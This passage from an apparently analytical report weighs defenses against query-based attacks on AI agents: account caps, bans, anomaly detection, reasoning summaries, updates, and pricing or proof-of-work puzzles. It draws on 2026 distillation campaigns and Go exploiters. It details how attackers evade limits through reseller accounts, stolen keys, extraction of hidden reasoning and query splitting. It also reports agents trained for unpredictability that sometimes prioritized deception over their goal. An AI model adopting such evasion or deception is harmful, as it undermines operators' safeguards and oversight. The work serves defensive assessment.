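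A stricter cap adds little to the attacker's cost in the top rows. At 100 moves per account, the Go expert would pay $80 instead of $10, but honest players would lose access partway through their first long game. The cap has much more effect in the bottom rows, where an attack that would have taken a weekend can require an organized effort to obtain accounts.

These figures are for a lifetime cap, which would eventually lock out every regular customer. A daily cap lets the attacker use the same accounts again the next day, so it mostly delays the attack. With a cap of 1,000 queries a day per account, 20 million queries take 200 days with 100 accounts and 4 days with 5,000.

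### What real campaigns managed

The best evidence on how many accounts an attacker can get comes from the distillation campaigns of 2026. Distillers want to copy a model rather than exploit it, but they also need a large number of live queries.

Anthropic reported the first group in February and a later one in a June letter to two US senators about Alibaba, which 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026) describes. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) covers the others against Claude, and *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) covers one against OpenAI. All the figures are approximate.

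| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories, reported in February | 16 million | 24,000 | not given | 670 in total |
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 860 |
| Zhipu, June | 770,000 | 273 | 10 | 280 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
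| Moonshot, requests from its own customers | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| Campaign against OpenAI, July 24 and 25 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 2 |

The number of exchanges per account varied widely around the averages. Moonshot made 3.4 million of the exchanges in the February report through "hundreds" of accounts, or at least 3,400 per account on average.

With a cap of 100 exchanges per account per day, Zhipu would have needed about 770 accounts instead of 273, and Alibaba would have needed 30,000 at its peak instead of 3,500. The other campaigns averaged far less than that per account. A cap low enough to affect them would also stop ordinary programmers, who can easily make more than 26 requests in a day. Anthropic has instead announced higher usage limits for Claude, alongside a deal for more computing capacity.

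Anthropic observed over 151 million exchanges from Alibaba between May and July, more than the 136 million moves needed to train the cyclic Go exploiter. At Alibaba's peak rate, 20 million queries would take a week. A large company can therefore get past account limits and make as many queries as even the most query-intensive exploiters need.

Few people who want an exploiter have as much to gain as a laboratory that copies a leading model, which saves much of the cost of developing its own and can justify thousands of accounts. Someone who wants to win money in an online game usually can't justify that many. Such a laboratory can also send all its requests at once, while an exploiter has to finish one batch of games before it can learn from them and play the next. With the robot exploiters' settings, a batch held about 33 full-length games, so more than 33 accounts would help to avoid caps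 but hardly speed up training.

One episode did resemble a search for an exploit. An unnamed laboratory sent Claude over 12,000 requests, each trying a different technique for extracting the model's reasoning, and then used the few successful techniques in a larger campaign. At 1,000 queries per account, that search would need 12 or 13 accounts. The failed attempts were the laboratory's main risk of being detected, since a classifier that recognizes them can end the search before any technique works.

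### Identity checks and bans

Identity checks raise *a*, the cost of an account. Checking everyone deters honest customers and forces the operator to store sensitive documents, so operators tend to check only some users. Anthropic can ask users to verify their identity when it detects signs of resale or access from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail.

Attackers have several ways around this. The reseller networks that served the distillers used false identities, stolen credit cards and stolen API keys, the credentials that let a program use a paid service. A stolen key gives the attacker the good reputation and generous limits of the company that owns it. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax.

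If the provider bans each account after *b* queries, and *b* is below the cap, the attacker needs *Q*/*b* accounts. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic banned some accounts less than two hours after they began an attack. The faster the service responds, the fewer accounts the attacker needs. A simulated robot that makes 67 decisions a second makes about 480,000 in two hours, so a training run of 20 million steps would need 42 accounts. A language model that answers one request every ten seconds gives 720 answers in that time, so collecting 192,000 responses would take 267 accounts.

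Banned attackers often come back quickly. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours, and calls private defenses "triage" that doesn't change the attackers' incentives. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) reports that OpenAI now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. At 1,000 queries per account, a robot exploiter would need about as many accounts as the upper end of that range, so attackers can clearly obtain enough.

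Still, every extra account gives the attacker another chance to make a mistake. If each account has a 1% chance of exposing the whole campaign, an attacker with two accounts escapes notice 98% of the time, one with 192 accounts about 15% of the time, and one with 20,000 practically never. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in synchronized patterns, which helped Anthropic connect them. Moonshot's were harder to connect because it used many types of account. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organization and act against all of them together. Banning the whole pool can undo weeks of work, whereas banning a single account costs the attacker only *a*.

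### Detecting suspicious queries

Searches for a harmful input send many nearly identical queries, because each one is a small change to an earlier one. Blacklight, a detector for image classifiers that researchers at the University of Chicago published in 2022, looks for this pattern in four steps:

1. Round the pixel values of each new image, so that tiny changes disappear.
2. Turn many overlapping stretches of pixels into short codes, called hashes.
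3. Store a small selection of these codes as the image's fingerprint.
4. Flag any new image whose fingerprint shares enough codes with a stored one.

Splitting queries among many accounts doesn't help an attacker evade Blacklight, because it compares the images submitted, not the accounts that sent them. It detected all eight attacks its developers tried, often after a handful of queries. Attacks adapted to this kind of detector have since succeeded against it.

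Comparing inputs is much less useful against an exploiter that trains by playing. Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, and honest players repeat popular openings, so similar positions are normal. An exploiter in training stands out because it plays thousands of games, loses nearly all of them at first, and later wins by steering toward the same strange positions. Spreading the games across more accounts can hide their number but not the positions, so an operator who reviews every game that a strong agent unexpectedly loses may find the exploit without identifying the attacker.

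With language models, the pattern across accounts also reveals more than any one query. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis, which looks harmless alone but not when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Google recognized one campaign of over 100,000 prompts in real time. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions used far more than one customer normally would. Training an exploiter could produce the same signs, unless the attacker stays well under the cap and accepts slower training.

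OpenAI first saw low-level activity from the July campaign on July 1 and stopped it on July 28, by which point the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. At the campaign's busiest rate of 8,000 prompts a day, an attacker could collect the 192,000 responses for the GPT-5 nano exploiter in 24 days, slightly less time than OpenAI took to stop the campaign. Twenty million queries would take nearly seven years. Detection within a month is therefore useful against attacks that need the most queries, but may come too late for those that need far fewer.

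### The cost of false alarms

Xu reports that Anthropic's classifiers for extraction attempts wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, OpenAI's account of its own defenses gives no comparable figure.

Even a low false-positive rate can affect many honest users. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and the classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it flags 90 from attackers and about 1,000 from honest users, so 92% of the flags are mistakes.

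An operator should therefore not ban an account on one flag. If mistakes happen independently at that rate, 63% of honest users will have at least one flag after 1,000 requests, but only 0.4% will have five or more. An attacker whose every request is an extraction attempt would reach five flags after about six requests. In practice, mistakes cluster, because users whose legitimate work resembles an attack, often security researchers, get flagged repeatedly.

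Graduated limits are a reasonable compromise. Anthropic lowers usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning, and charges for the requests it blocks. Most honest users never notice such a limit, but an attacker needs more accounts to get the same number of useful answers. Operators also have a financial reason to detect less than they could. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, who were paying for trillions of tokens (the pieces of text by which developers charge).

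### Revealing less with each response

An operator can also make each query less informative, for example by returning only actions and no scores, although the newest attacks on image classifiers need few queries even without scores. Hiding the scores also removes something that honest users may be paying for. A Go player who reviews games with a program wants its estimate of each move, not just the move it would play.

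In a comparable measure, language-model developers show a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. Two experiments tested how much this hampers someone training a copy.

| Developer and test | Copy trained on summaries | Copy trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, programming | 71.8% | 80.4% |
| OpenAI, exploiting known software flaws | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| OpenAI, a second security test | 30.6% | 38.4% |

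Copies trained on summaries were worse but still learned a great deal. When OpenAI let its copies reason only briefly, the one trained on summaries even scored higher on the first security test, at 18.0% against 13.6%. Restricting outputs therefore works best with a cap on queries, because an attacker who learns less from each response will want more responses.

A restriction works only if the attacker can't get around it. In OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, as 日本時事新聞 reports, automated attackers extracted the reasoning behind an earlier answer in 54.0% of attempts on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. (The models differ as well as the defenses, so the defenses may not deserve all the credit.)

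Part of the improvement comes from tying the model's reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If a developer edits an earlier message, OpenAI's service discards the reasoning that followed. Anthropic stops new API accounts from altering the messages that come before Claude's reasoning. This also affects honest developers, because many programs shorten or rewrite old messages to save space. The model then has to reason again, which adds cost and delay and can make the answer worse.

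This resembles taking away an attacker's resets, though neither company designed it against exploiters. An attacker who can rewrite the conversation can return to round nine of a negotiation and test a different message with one call, while an attacker who can only add to it has to replay the first eight rounds, so each test takes nine calls. The resemblance is imperfect because an attacker can still start a new conversation by describing the earlier rounds, though the agent may respond differently to a description.

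Withholding recordings forces an attacker to collect examples live before building a surrogate, but it also takes the recordings away from fans, analysts and researchers. In Casper's football experiment, collecting the examples live would have added about 3 million steps.

Operators often don't control all the recordings, either. Anyone who plays the agent can save the games. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who got them from apps and routing services that customers had used. The operator then sees only the customers' original queries and can't tell that an attacker will end up with the answers. Recordings that are already public will stay available but become less useful as the agent changes.

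### Changing the agent

An update can make an exploit useless immediately, as one did with KataGo's gift exploiter. But if the underlying weakness remains, the attacker only needs to adjust the exploiter, as new attacks on defended versions of KataGo showed.

What matters is whether the attacker can adjust it before the next update. Let *R* be the number of live queries this takes, *r* the number the attacker can make per day, and *T* the number of days between updates. The exploiter then works for this share of the time:

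share of time = 1 − *R* / (*r* × *T*)

A cap and regular updates can together keep an attacker from ever catching up, which neither does alone. This happens when the exploiter takes longer to adjust to an update than the time until the next one. The large-ring exploiter took about 53 million moves to adjust. An attacker with 5,000 accounts, each capped at 1,000 moves a day, could make 5 million moves a day and would need almost 11 days. The exploiter would then work about 65% of the time with monthly updates, but would never be ready with updates every ten days. If the cap were 300 moves a day, monthly updates would be enough to keep it from ever being ready.

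The formula assumes that each update breaks the exploit, but frequent small updates may not. A developer who validates a safety-critical agent before release also has to repeat the tests for each update, and any update can introduce new weaknesses. Updates don't discourage a well-organized attacker either. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

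An operator can also change the agent only for suspected attackers. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers to make the data they collect less useful. An exploiter trained on altered responses would learn to beat the altered agent instead of the one other users face. The attacker might notice only after losing real games, unless they tested the exploiter from an unsuspected account during training. The agencies' advisory describes distillers who already run quality checks to detect such changes. Altered responses are also worse than a refusal for honest users who get them by mistake, because those users won't know to complain.

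### Randomizing the agent

Randomness in the agent's play makes results noisier, so an attacker needs more games to compare two strategies. The attacker can still train an exploiter by learning what works against the agent on average. Most agents would also have to play worse to become truly unpredictable.

A more selective approach is to train an agent to be hard to predict. Shymanski, Nivison and Sen (2026), in *Surrogate-Augmented Deception in Reinforcement Learning (SAD-RL)*, do this by building a surrogate into the training. After each game, a decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no questions) learns to predict the agent's moves from some of the game's positions. The software then tests the tree on other positions from the same game and gives the agent this reward:

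[(1 − λ) × result + λ × (1 − 2*A*)] × steps left

Here *A* is the share of moves the tree predicted correctly, and λ sets how much unpredictability matters compared with winning. The result is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. With λ at 0.25, an agent that succeeds while the tree predicts 80% of its moves gets 0.60 for each remaining step. If the tree predicts 40%, the agent gets 0.80.

Shymanski and colleagues tested this on an agent that crosses a grid while an opponent places obstacles, and on a "minnow" that must get past a pursuing "shark". The agents became harder to predict and still did their tasks well, but some settings produced agents that prioritized deception over reaching the goal.

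The trees were much weaker than a real attacker's surrogate would be. In the grid game, each tree made at most three yes-or-no checks on a position, so it could distinguish at most eight kinds of situation. An agent that such a tree can't predict might still be easy for a neural network to imitate. The method also assumes that the opponent studies the agent's recent games but doesn't learn while playing. Even if the method worked completely, it would only make surrogates harder to build, and an exploiter could still train against the live agent without predicting its moves.

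### The effect on outside testers

Limits on queries also apply to people who look for weaknesses in order to report them. They often hinder these testers more than they hinder attackers, because an attacker who reaches the cap opens another account under a false name, while an honest tester stops. With a cap of 20 games, a tester who wins none of them can rule out only success rates above about 15%.

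Operators lose useful information this way. Johnson writes that in August 2026, outside researchers reported a flaw to OpenAI similar to the one the July campaign had used. In November, OpenAI's new usage policy explicitly banned attempts to extract protected reasoning, including by people who don't train models themselves. According to 日本時事新聞, that wording could cover a researcher who repeats the August test without permission.

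A provider could respond by giving approved testers higher limits, but attackers apply for those too. Anthropic found that security research programs, education accounts and startup accounts were among the routes attackers most often used to set up fraudulent accounts, and it tightened verification for all three. An established research group can probably pass such checks. An amateur who has noticed something odd may not bother with them, though players who simply turned up to try OpenAI's first Dota 2 bot found tricks that worked against it.

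An operator can avoid part of this conflict by running tests on a separate copy of the agent. Testers can then make as many queries as they need, and the caps and detectors on the live service can stay strict. The copy has to match the deployed version and settings, or the results may not apply. The operator also has to keep it from leaking, since anyone who obtained it could train an exploiter without querying the live service.

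## Pricing queries: a worked estimate

An operator can charge for queries as well as capping them. Whether a price deters an attacker depends on how much the attack would earn:

profit = *V* − *C* − *p* × *Q*

*V* is the amount the attacker expects to gain, *Q* is the number of live queries the attack needs, and *p* is the price of each query. *C* covers all other costs, such as computation, extra accounts and the expected cost of being caught. Profit falls to zero when:

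*p* = (*V* − *C*) / *Q*

At any price above this, the attack loses money. If *C* is larger than *V*, it loses money even when queries are free.

*V* has to account for the chance that the exploit fails. If an exploit would earn $20,000 but has only an even chance of working, *V* is $10,000. *V* should also include whatever the attacker could earn by selling the exploiter, and *Q* should include failed training runs.

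*C* is the hardest to find in published work. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a study of attacks that copy models, points out that researchers who attacked commercial services reported what they paid for queries but left out the cost of training the copy and finding a suitable design for it. An operator who leaves out *C* will err on the safe side by setting the price higher than necessary.

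### A Go service at ten cents a game

The passing exploiter trained for 91,800 games and the cyclic exploiter for 1.01 million, all on local copies of KataGo. If a service charged $0.10 a game to play a strong Go program, that many games would cost $9,180 for the passing exploiter and $101,000 for the cyclic one. Someone who had learned an exploit elsewhere, like the expert who won 14 games out of 15, would pay $1.50 for 15 games.

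The two training bills are probably too low because this service offers neither weaker versions of its agent nor direct access to the agent's network. Wang and colleagues had both for KataGo, and they used the weaker versions as additional training opponents and the network to plan moves.

For the other costs, suppose a GPU like the one in their estimates rents for $10 a day. The passing exploiter's 20.4 GPU-days would cost about $200, and the cyclic exploiter's 2,223 GPU-days would cost about $22,000. Roughly nine tenths of the cyclic exploiter's cost was for KataGo's own search, which the operator runs on the live service, so the attacker would pay about $2,200.

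An attacker could also build a surrogate from recorded games and do most of the training against that. Nobody appears to have measured this route for Go, so the table uses two guesses:

- **Small saving:** the attacker needs 8/15 as many live games, the proportion that Casper's football experiment suggests when the attacker has to collect the examples live.
- **Large saving:** the attacker plays 5,000 games to collect about 675,000 of the program's moves, then 50,000 more to fine-tune the exploiter.

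Both guesses allow the full $22,000 for computation, since the attacker now has to run the surrogate.

| Route | Live games | Charge for games | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing exploiter, trained live | 91,800 | $9,180 | $200 |
| Cyclic exploiter, trained live | 1.01 million | $101,000 | $2,200 |
| Cyclic exploiter, surrogate with small saving | 539,000 | $53,900 | up to $22,000 |
| Cyclic exploiter, surrogate with large saving | 55,000 | $5,500 | $22,000 |
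| Exploit learned elsewhere | 15 | $1.50 | the player's time |
| Honest player, three games a day for a year | 1,095 | $110 | none |

Training the passing exploiter live would cost the same as 84 years of the honest player's games, and training the cyclic one the same as 922 years. A flat price therefore makes live training much more expensive than ordinary use. But someone who already has a working exploit pays only what the honest player pays for five days of games.

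An attacker with a copy of the program can train the cyclic exploiter for about 2 cents of computation per game and pay the service nothing until the exploiter is ready.

### Which input decides the answer

The next table gives the break-even price per game for four values of *V*. It uses the other costs from the table above and counts the expert's time as free.

| Expected gain | Passing, trained live | Cyclic, trained live | Cyclic, surrogate with large saving | Learned elsewhere |
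|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $0.009 | never pays | never pays | $67 |
| $10,000 | $0.11 | $0.008 | never pays | $667 |
| $100,000 | $1.09 | $0.097 | $1.42 | $6,667 |
| $1 million | $10.89 | $0.99 | $17.78 | $66,667 |

At $0.10 a game, an attacker who expects to gain $100,000 would lose about $3,000 by training the cyclic exploiter live. If a surrogate produced the savings assumed in the table, the same attacker would make $72,500.

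Doubling *Q* halves the break-even price and doubling *V* roughly doubles it, but *Q* has the wider plausible range. The number of games, *Q*, varies by a factor of 67,000, depending on whether the attacker learns on the service or somewhere else. The gain, *V*, could vary by a factor of 1,000, and the price the operator might choose by a factor of 100, from a cent to a dollar. An assessor should therefore spend most of the effort on *Q*, starting with whether attackers can get a copy of the agent or something similar.

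Raising the price is a poor defense against an exploit learned elsewhere. An increase from $0.10 to $1 a game adds $13.50 to the expert's bill and $985 a year to the honest player's. If the exploit were worth $1,000, the price would have to reach $67 a game to stop the expert, and the honest player would pay $73,000 a year.

The passing column applies only to a program that plays without search. Against a service that uses 32 visits per move, the passing exploiter's *V* is zero, so it isn't worth training at any price.

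### Stakes as a price

Competition can put a price on queries even if the operator charges no fee. If both sides put up a stake and the winner takes both stakes, an exploiter in training loses money in each of its many defeats.

Suppose the exploiter trains for *N* games at a stake of *S* and wins a share *w* of them. Afterwards it plays *M* games at the same stake and wins a share *q*. Then:

loss during training = *N* × (1 − 2*w*) × *S*

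gain afterwards = *M* × (2*q* − 1) × *S*

An exploiter that wins 25% of its 91,800 training games loses a net 45,900 stakes. If it wins 95% of its games after training, it takes another 51,000 games to win those stakes back.

The attacker needs 51,000 games to break even whether each is worth $1 or $100, because the stake scales gains and losses equally. A higher stake requires more money to begin with, $45,900 at $1 a game and $459,000 at $10. But it also raises the later winnings by the same factor, which makes fixed costs such as computation easier to recover.

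Training at low stakes and then playing at high ones helps the attacker most. If the service offers both $1 and $100 games, the attacker can train at $1 and recover the loss in 510 games at $100. Free practice games against the same agent remove the training loss. An operator who relies on stakes to deter attackers should therefore keep the range of stakes narrow and use a different agent for practice games.

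Stakes also work better when the operator reacts quickly. An exploiter that plays 1,000 games before the operator blocks it earns 900 stakes, less than the 45,900 it lost while learning.

None of this deters someone who learned the exploit elsewhere. A player who wins 14 of 15 games at even stakes comes out 13 stakes ahead, so a high minimum makes the service more attractive to that player. (Honest players would lose nearly every even-stakes game against a superhuman Go program, so the example suits poker better, or Go with a handicap.)

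### What attacks cost at current prices

Language-model services usually charge separate rates for the tokens a user sends and the tokens the model returns. OpenAI's price list gives these rates for its GPT-6 models, per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 |

The news site Forkast reported in September 2026 that Astra cost the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Both companies have since released newer models, so an assessor should look up the current price of the exact model the agent uses.

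To estimate the price per query, suppose each response in a negotiation uses 1,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens. Each response would then cost 2.5 cents on Astra, 0.5 cents on Sol and 0.025 cents on Luna. It took 192,000 responses before an exploiter began to beat GPT-5 nano. That many responses would cost $4,800 on Astra, $960 on Sol and $48 on Luna. A stronger model might take more responses to exploit, so the figure for Astra could be too low.

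The company that deploys the agent often pays this cost instead of the attacker. For example, a shop that lets customers bargain with an AI agent normally doesn't charge them for the conversation, so *p* is zero for the attacker and the shop pays for all 192,000 responses.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report the measured cost of their 121 queries per altered image. *SNAPRAG* (2026) tests an attack that copies passages from the private document collection a chatbot consults. The attack ran on small open models until it had copied half of a 1,000-passage collection, and the paper then priced the recorded tokens at a GPT-6 model's rates on October 12, 2026. This gives the cost of the same traffic on that model but doesn't show that the attack would work there.

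| Attack | Live queries | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Altered image, GPT-5 | 121 | $0.15 |
| Altered image, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 121 | $0.21 |
| Altered image, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 121 | $0.21 |
| Copying half a collection, at GPT-6 Luna's rates | 209 to 953 | $0.33 to $0.60 |
| Copying half a collection, at GPT-6 Astra's rates | 209 to 953 | $33 to $60 |

These are small sums for anyone with something to gain. Prices also vary much more between models than between attacks, since Astra costs 100 times as much as Luna for the same text.

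An attack that makes fewer queries can cost more. On one collection, *SNAPRAG*'s attack made 209 queries and cost $42.17 at Astra's rates, while an older attack made 260 and cost $37.85 because its queries produced less output. An operator who charges by the token should therefore estimate an attack's tokens as well as its queries.

In the image attack, an attacker can avoid query charges by using a local model, which took about nine minutes of GPU time per image, or 6 cents at $10 a day. Querying the target instead raises the success rate by only a few points, so each additional success costs about $3.50 to $5.20, far more than trying another picture locally.

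Halving the number of queries to the target would halve the bill but remove the benefit of querying it. With 61 queries, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy succeeded on 90% of images against GPT-5, 79% against Gemini and 59% against Claude. These rates are two to five percentage points lower than those of the local version, which makes no queries to the target. A higher price would lead this attacker to switch to the local version, so it would not prevent the attack.

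OpenAI takes 30% off eligible background requests to GPT-6.2 Astra and several other models if the customer accepts a two-hour window, and 40% off for an eight-hour window. These discounts suit an attacker who can wait, such as one collecting examples for a surrogate, but not one training an exploiter.

The run against GPT-5 nano needed about 3,000 replies in sequence (150 training steps with 20 replies per game) before the learner began to win. If every reply took the full two hours, the replies alone would take 250 days.

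### Charging suspicious users more

Under a flat price, honest players and attackers pay the same for each game. Graduated pricing is meant to charge attackers more, by raising the price for heavy use or for queries that look suspicious.

Suppose the Go service charges $0.10 for each of the first 100 games a month and $1 for each game after that. A player who plays three games a day never reaches the higher rate. Training the passing exploiter from one account in a single month would cost $91,710, instead of $9,180 at the lower rate. But an attacker can spread the games over 918 accounts and stay at the lower rate. If accounts cost $5 each, the total is $13,770, so the higher rate adds only 5 cents a game to the attacker's cost.

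If suspicious queries are priced higher, attackers can change which queries they send. *Rewriting the Budget* proves that the expected cost of its search for a classifier's decision boundary grows at most in proportion to *c* / log(*c* + 1), where *c* is the price of a flagged query relative to an ordinary one. Raising *c* 100-fold, from 10 to 1,000, therefore raises that limit about 35-fold.

Charging for blocked queries also raises the price of each answered one. In one of *SNAPRAG*'s tests, a content filter blocked 40.8% of the attack's queries, but the attack still recovered about half of the documents. If the service charged for the blocked queries, each answered query would cost the attacker 1.7 times the normal price.

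A free service can charge in computation instead of money. In a proof-of-work system, the user's computer must solve a puzzle before it gets an answer. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, adapted this idea to slow down people who copy image classifiers. Their system works as follows:

1. The operator trains a group of models on its own data and has them vote on each query. A close vote means that the answer reveals more about the data.
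2. The system adds up how much each user's queries have revealed, and compares the total with what an honest user would have learned from the same number of queries.
3. The server sends a puzzle whose difficulty grows exponentially with the difference. The user must find text that, when added to a given string and run through a scrambling function called a hash, produces a result starting with a certain number of zeros.
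4. The server checks the solution with a single hash and releases the answer.

If the result must start with *k* zero bits, the user needs 2^*k* attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the work.

The table shows their results for CIFAR-10. The times cover all of a user's queries, and the last column shows the accuracy of the stolen copy.

| User | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of copy |
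|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | |
| Copier with similar pictures | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 92% |
| Copier with pictures from other categories | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 88% |
| Copier with only synthetic pictures | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87% |

The honest user waits 23% longer, and the copier with unrelated pictures takes 174 times as long. But the most successful copier is slowed about as much as the honest user, because both send the same kind of picture and the system can't tell them apart. The design also relies on honest users sending typical data, so a legitimate customer with unusual pictures would get the puzzles meant for attackers.

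Even the slowed-down attackers spend very little on the puzzles. If a processor core rents for 5 cents an hour, 24 hours of puzzles cost $1.20 and 34 days cost about $41. To match the Go service's charge of $0.10, a puzzle would have to keep one core busy for two hours per game, which no honest player would accept. A fee is a better deterrent wherever customers can pay one, because proof-of-work mostly causes delay, and attackers can shorten the delay by using more machines.

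Splitting queries among accounts weakens this system too, because the puzzle's difficulty depends on each account's total. With the settings Dziedzic and colleagues used, the puzzle for an excess of 1,000 units on one account is about 830 times as long as the puzzle for an excess of 100. Splitting the larger excess evenly among ten accounts would mean solving ten of the shorter puzzles, which takes a little over 1% of the work.

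Dziedzic and colleagues reply that the attacker still has to solve puzzles for every account. They also suggest basing the difficulty on what each query reveals alone, so that splitting queries across accounts wouldn't reduce the work. This should work in principle, but they left building and testing it for future work. It would also ignore the information in a user's history.

*Caliber* (2026) proposes adding random errors to the scores a service returns. This raises *Q* instead of *p*, because an attacker who wants accurate scores has to repeat each query and average the results. Averaging *n* replies shrinks the typical error by a factor of √*n*, so cutting it to a tenth means sending each query 100 times, which raises the attacker's bill as much as multiplying the price by 100. The noise does nothing against an attacker who only needs to know which action the agent chose, and it also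 affects honest users who pay for the scores.

Newer puzzles target attackers who use AI agents to operate the service. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* that anyone with GPUs or a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) can solve hash puzzles cheaply. Their puzzles are word games that make a language model use up tokens. Each clue has a one-word answer from a subject such as physics or sociology, and the first letters of the answers spell a hidden word. Solving the puzzles cost up to 9.2 times as much as generating them.

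These puzzles are hardest on human customers. An AI agent using a web browser solved all of them in two to five minutes, while people took 11 minutes and solved only some. The puzzles may suit a service used mainly by programs, but on a Go server they would drive away human players and not bots.
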